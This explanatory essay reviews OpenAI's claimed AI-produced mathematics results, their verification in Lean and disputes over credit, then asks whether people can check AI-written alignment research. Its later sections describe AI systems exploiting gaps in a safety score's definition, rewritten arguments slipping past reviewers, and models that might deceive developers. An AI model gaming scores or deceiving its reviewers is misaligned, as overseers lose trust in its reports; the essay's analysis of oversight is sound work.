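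The three withdrawals out of 722, about 0.4 per cent, count only the mistakes that somebody found in a day, so they do not give the error rate. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, with some serious errors among those that lack a Lean proof. A mistake can also spread, as the sign error showed, so Xie records which manuscripts depend on unverified ones.

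Specialists who began reading the manuscripts found their quality uneven. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 close to his field, considered only seven relevant and said just one had a formal proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some texts "AI garbage" that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, in Chile, noticed that the ones he read cited other people's work better.

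Irving Kaplansky conjectured that, in a certain kind of algebra built from a group, ab = 1 always implies ba = 1. OpenAI claims to have found counterexamples to this and to a related conjecture. By November, other mathematicians were publishing on the same questions. *A Note on the OpenAI Construction of Counterexamples to the Kaplansky Direct-Finiteness* (2026) cites two such papers, one of which claims that Kaplansky's conjectures also fail for another class of groups. Such papers suggest that mathematicians take OpenAI's constructions seriously, though they may not have checked every step.

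A stronger theorem may settle part of another claim. One October manuscript states that the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis implies this, so if the November proof of the hypothesis is right, this part of the claim is true. The manuscript's claim also extends to a wider family of functions that the Riemann Hypothesis doesn't cover.

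For most of the 372 families, nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed or refuted the main claim.

### What the advisory group asked for

OpenAI had consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the panel wanted AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power used, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing.

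OpenAI followed only some of this advice. It published an average computing cost, summaries of some of the model's reasoning and the number of problems attempted. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI left out the prompts and the computing time for individual problems, and did not name the model. Engadget also says the panel confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the panel has not endorsed them.

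The number of attempts partly addresses Wood's warning from May, but it does not give a success rate, because one family can cover several problems and OpenAI chose which results to publish. Sutherland wants the company to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. He also doubts OpenAI's statement that a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt, and will treat it as unverified until others can use the model. A Lean proof can show that a theorem is true, but not how much help the model had.

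### The status of the Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved a blow-up is possible. About 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours, and checking the proof in Lean took another 17. The written proof is 165 pages long.

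The institute accepts an answer to any of four versions of the problem. Two ask for a proof that the flow stays smooth when no outside force acts on it. The other two ask for an example of a flow that breaks down, and allow a smooth outside force. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have solved both breakdown versions, using a smooth force acting on a fluid that starts at rest. Either result would be enough for the prize, but neither would show whether a flow can break down without an outside force, a distinction missing from a headline that calls the problem "solved".

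Scientific American wrote that the Lean certificate "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. That claim is reasonable for the derivation, and checking the formal statement against the problem should be easier than for Connes's conjecture because the institute published the problem's exact wording long ago. At a conference in September, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem (Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*), but he works for OpenAI, so this is not independent confirmation.

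The claim has no official recognition yet. According to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*, the institute's rules require a solution to appear in a suitable publication, stand for at least two years and win general acceptance. OpenAI says it will not claim the prize.

Much of the argument since September has been about credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for about a year, and Buckmaster said OpenAI began only after hearing of their progress. OpenAI denied using their work, though it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising the company for announcing the result before writing up the proof properly or citing earlier work.

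### Is checking easier than producing?

Anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those factors from 8,051 takes longer. A computer can easily multiply numbers with many hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a practical way to factor numbers that large on an ordinary computer. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that in much of life, checking work is easier than doing it. It is easier to see who won a match than to win it, easier to compare phones than to build one, and easier to referee a paper than to write it. If he is right, people can supervise AI systems that do a job better than people can.

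The unit distance result supports his view. The problem had been open for 80 years, but a few experts could check the solution and explain it in four pages. Proof assistants make such checking even easier.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubts that this extends to problems people don't understand. He argued in 2023 that clients who don't understand a problem can't outsource it, because they will ask for the wrong thing and won't notice when the result is bad. In 2022 he had given the example of portable air conditioners, many of which have a single hose that blows hot air out of the window. An equal amount of warm air seeps in from outside, which wastes some of the cooling. Buyers feel the cold stream in front of the machine and give it high ratings. Other people disputed how much cooling these machines lose, which owners can hardly judge from the cold stream alone.

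A buyer could measure the problem by putting thermometers in the other rooms, but would first have to suspect it. Leike's examples are most convincing when the test is obvious, as the score is in a match, while Wentworth's is convincing because the buyer is using the wrong test. The same regress arises with specifications, since a standard can be hard to check even when checking against it may be easy. A client therefore doesn't need to understand everything the expert does, but must know, or be able to find out, which failures would matter.

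Repeated attempts also put a human checker at a disadvantage. Suppose a reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of noticing the flaw in a bad argument, and a model rewrites the argument after each rejection. If the reviewer's chance stays the same, there is a 65 per cent chance that one of the first ten versions gets through. Training that rewards acceptance has the same effect, even without any intent to deceive. A kernel without bugs would reject every faulty proof, however many were submitted.

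### Judging AI-written alignment research

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers hope AI will do much of it, partly because AI systems are advancing faster than human researchers can study them. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished research that people can check by experiment or formal proof from conceptual research, which they must judge mainly by thinking about the arguments.

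| AI-written claim | How people could check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "This monitor catches 95 per cent of attacks" | Another team tries new attacks | Attacks that neither team thought of |
| "No small change to this input alters the answer" | A formal proof | Whether larger changes matter |
| "A model trained this way will never deceive its developers" | Experts look for flaws in the argument | Almost everything, until such a model exists |

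In mathematics, a conceptual argument usually leads to a statement that somebody can eventually prove or refute. The third claim in the table may never lead to such a statement. Even an experiment on today's models cannot fully settle the claim, because a more capable model might behave differently when it has a real chance to deceive someone.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that people should be cautious even about claims they can check. An AI system doing research and told to improve a safety score could exploit gaps in the score's definition, as Tan's models did with their specifications, and its report would look like progress. In software for AI research, AI-written changes were also somewhat less likely than other changes to get a formal review from a second person.

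Conceptual claims are even harder to check, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. METR could identify the faults in a survey, but it relied mainly on evidence from months of public use to assess the conclusion. No such evidence exists for a training method that nobody has tried on a much more powerful model.

If a model produced 722 conceptual arguments about alignment in a day, reviewers would be worse off than the mathematicians were in October. No proof-checking kernel could reject the invalid ones, and a wrong argument might never lead to an obvious contradiction. It would also be harder to find a counterpart to Song's theorem, which supports an earlier result without anyone having to read its proof.

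Carlsmith sees some hope in doing the checkable research first. Better tools for studying a model's internals, for example, might show whether it believes its own argument, which would help people judge its conceptual work. Developers could also test their reviewers by taking sound arguments, inserting a flaw into half of them and counting how many flaws the reviewers find. If reviewers miss four in ten flaws in three-page arguments, a developer should not rely heavily on their approval of a 300-page one.
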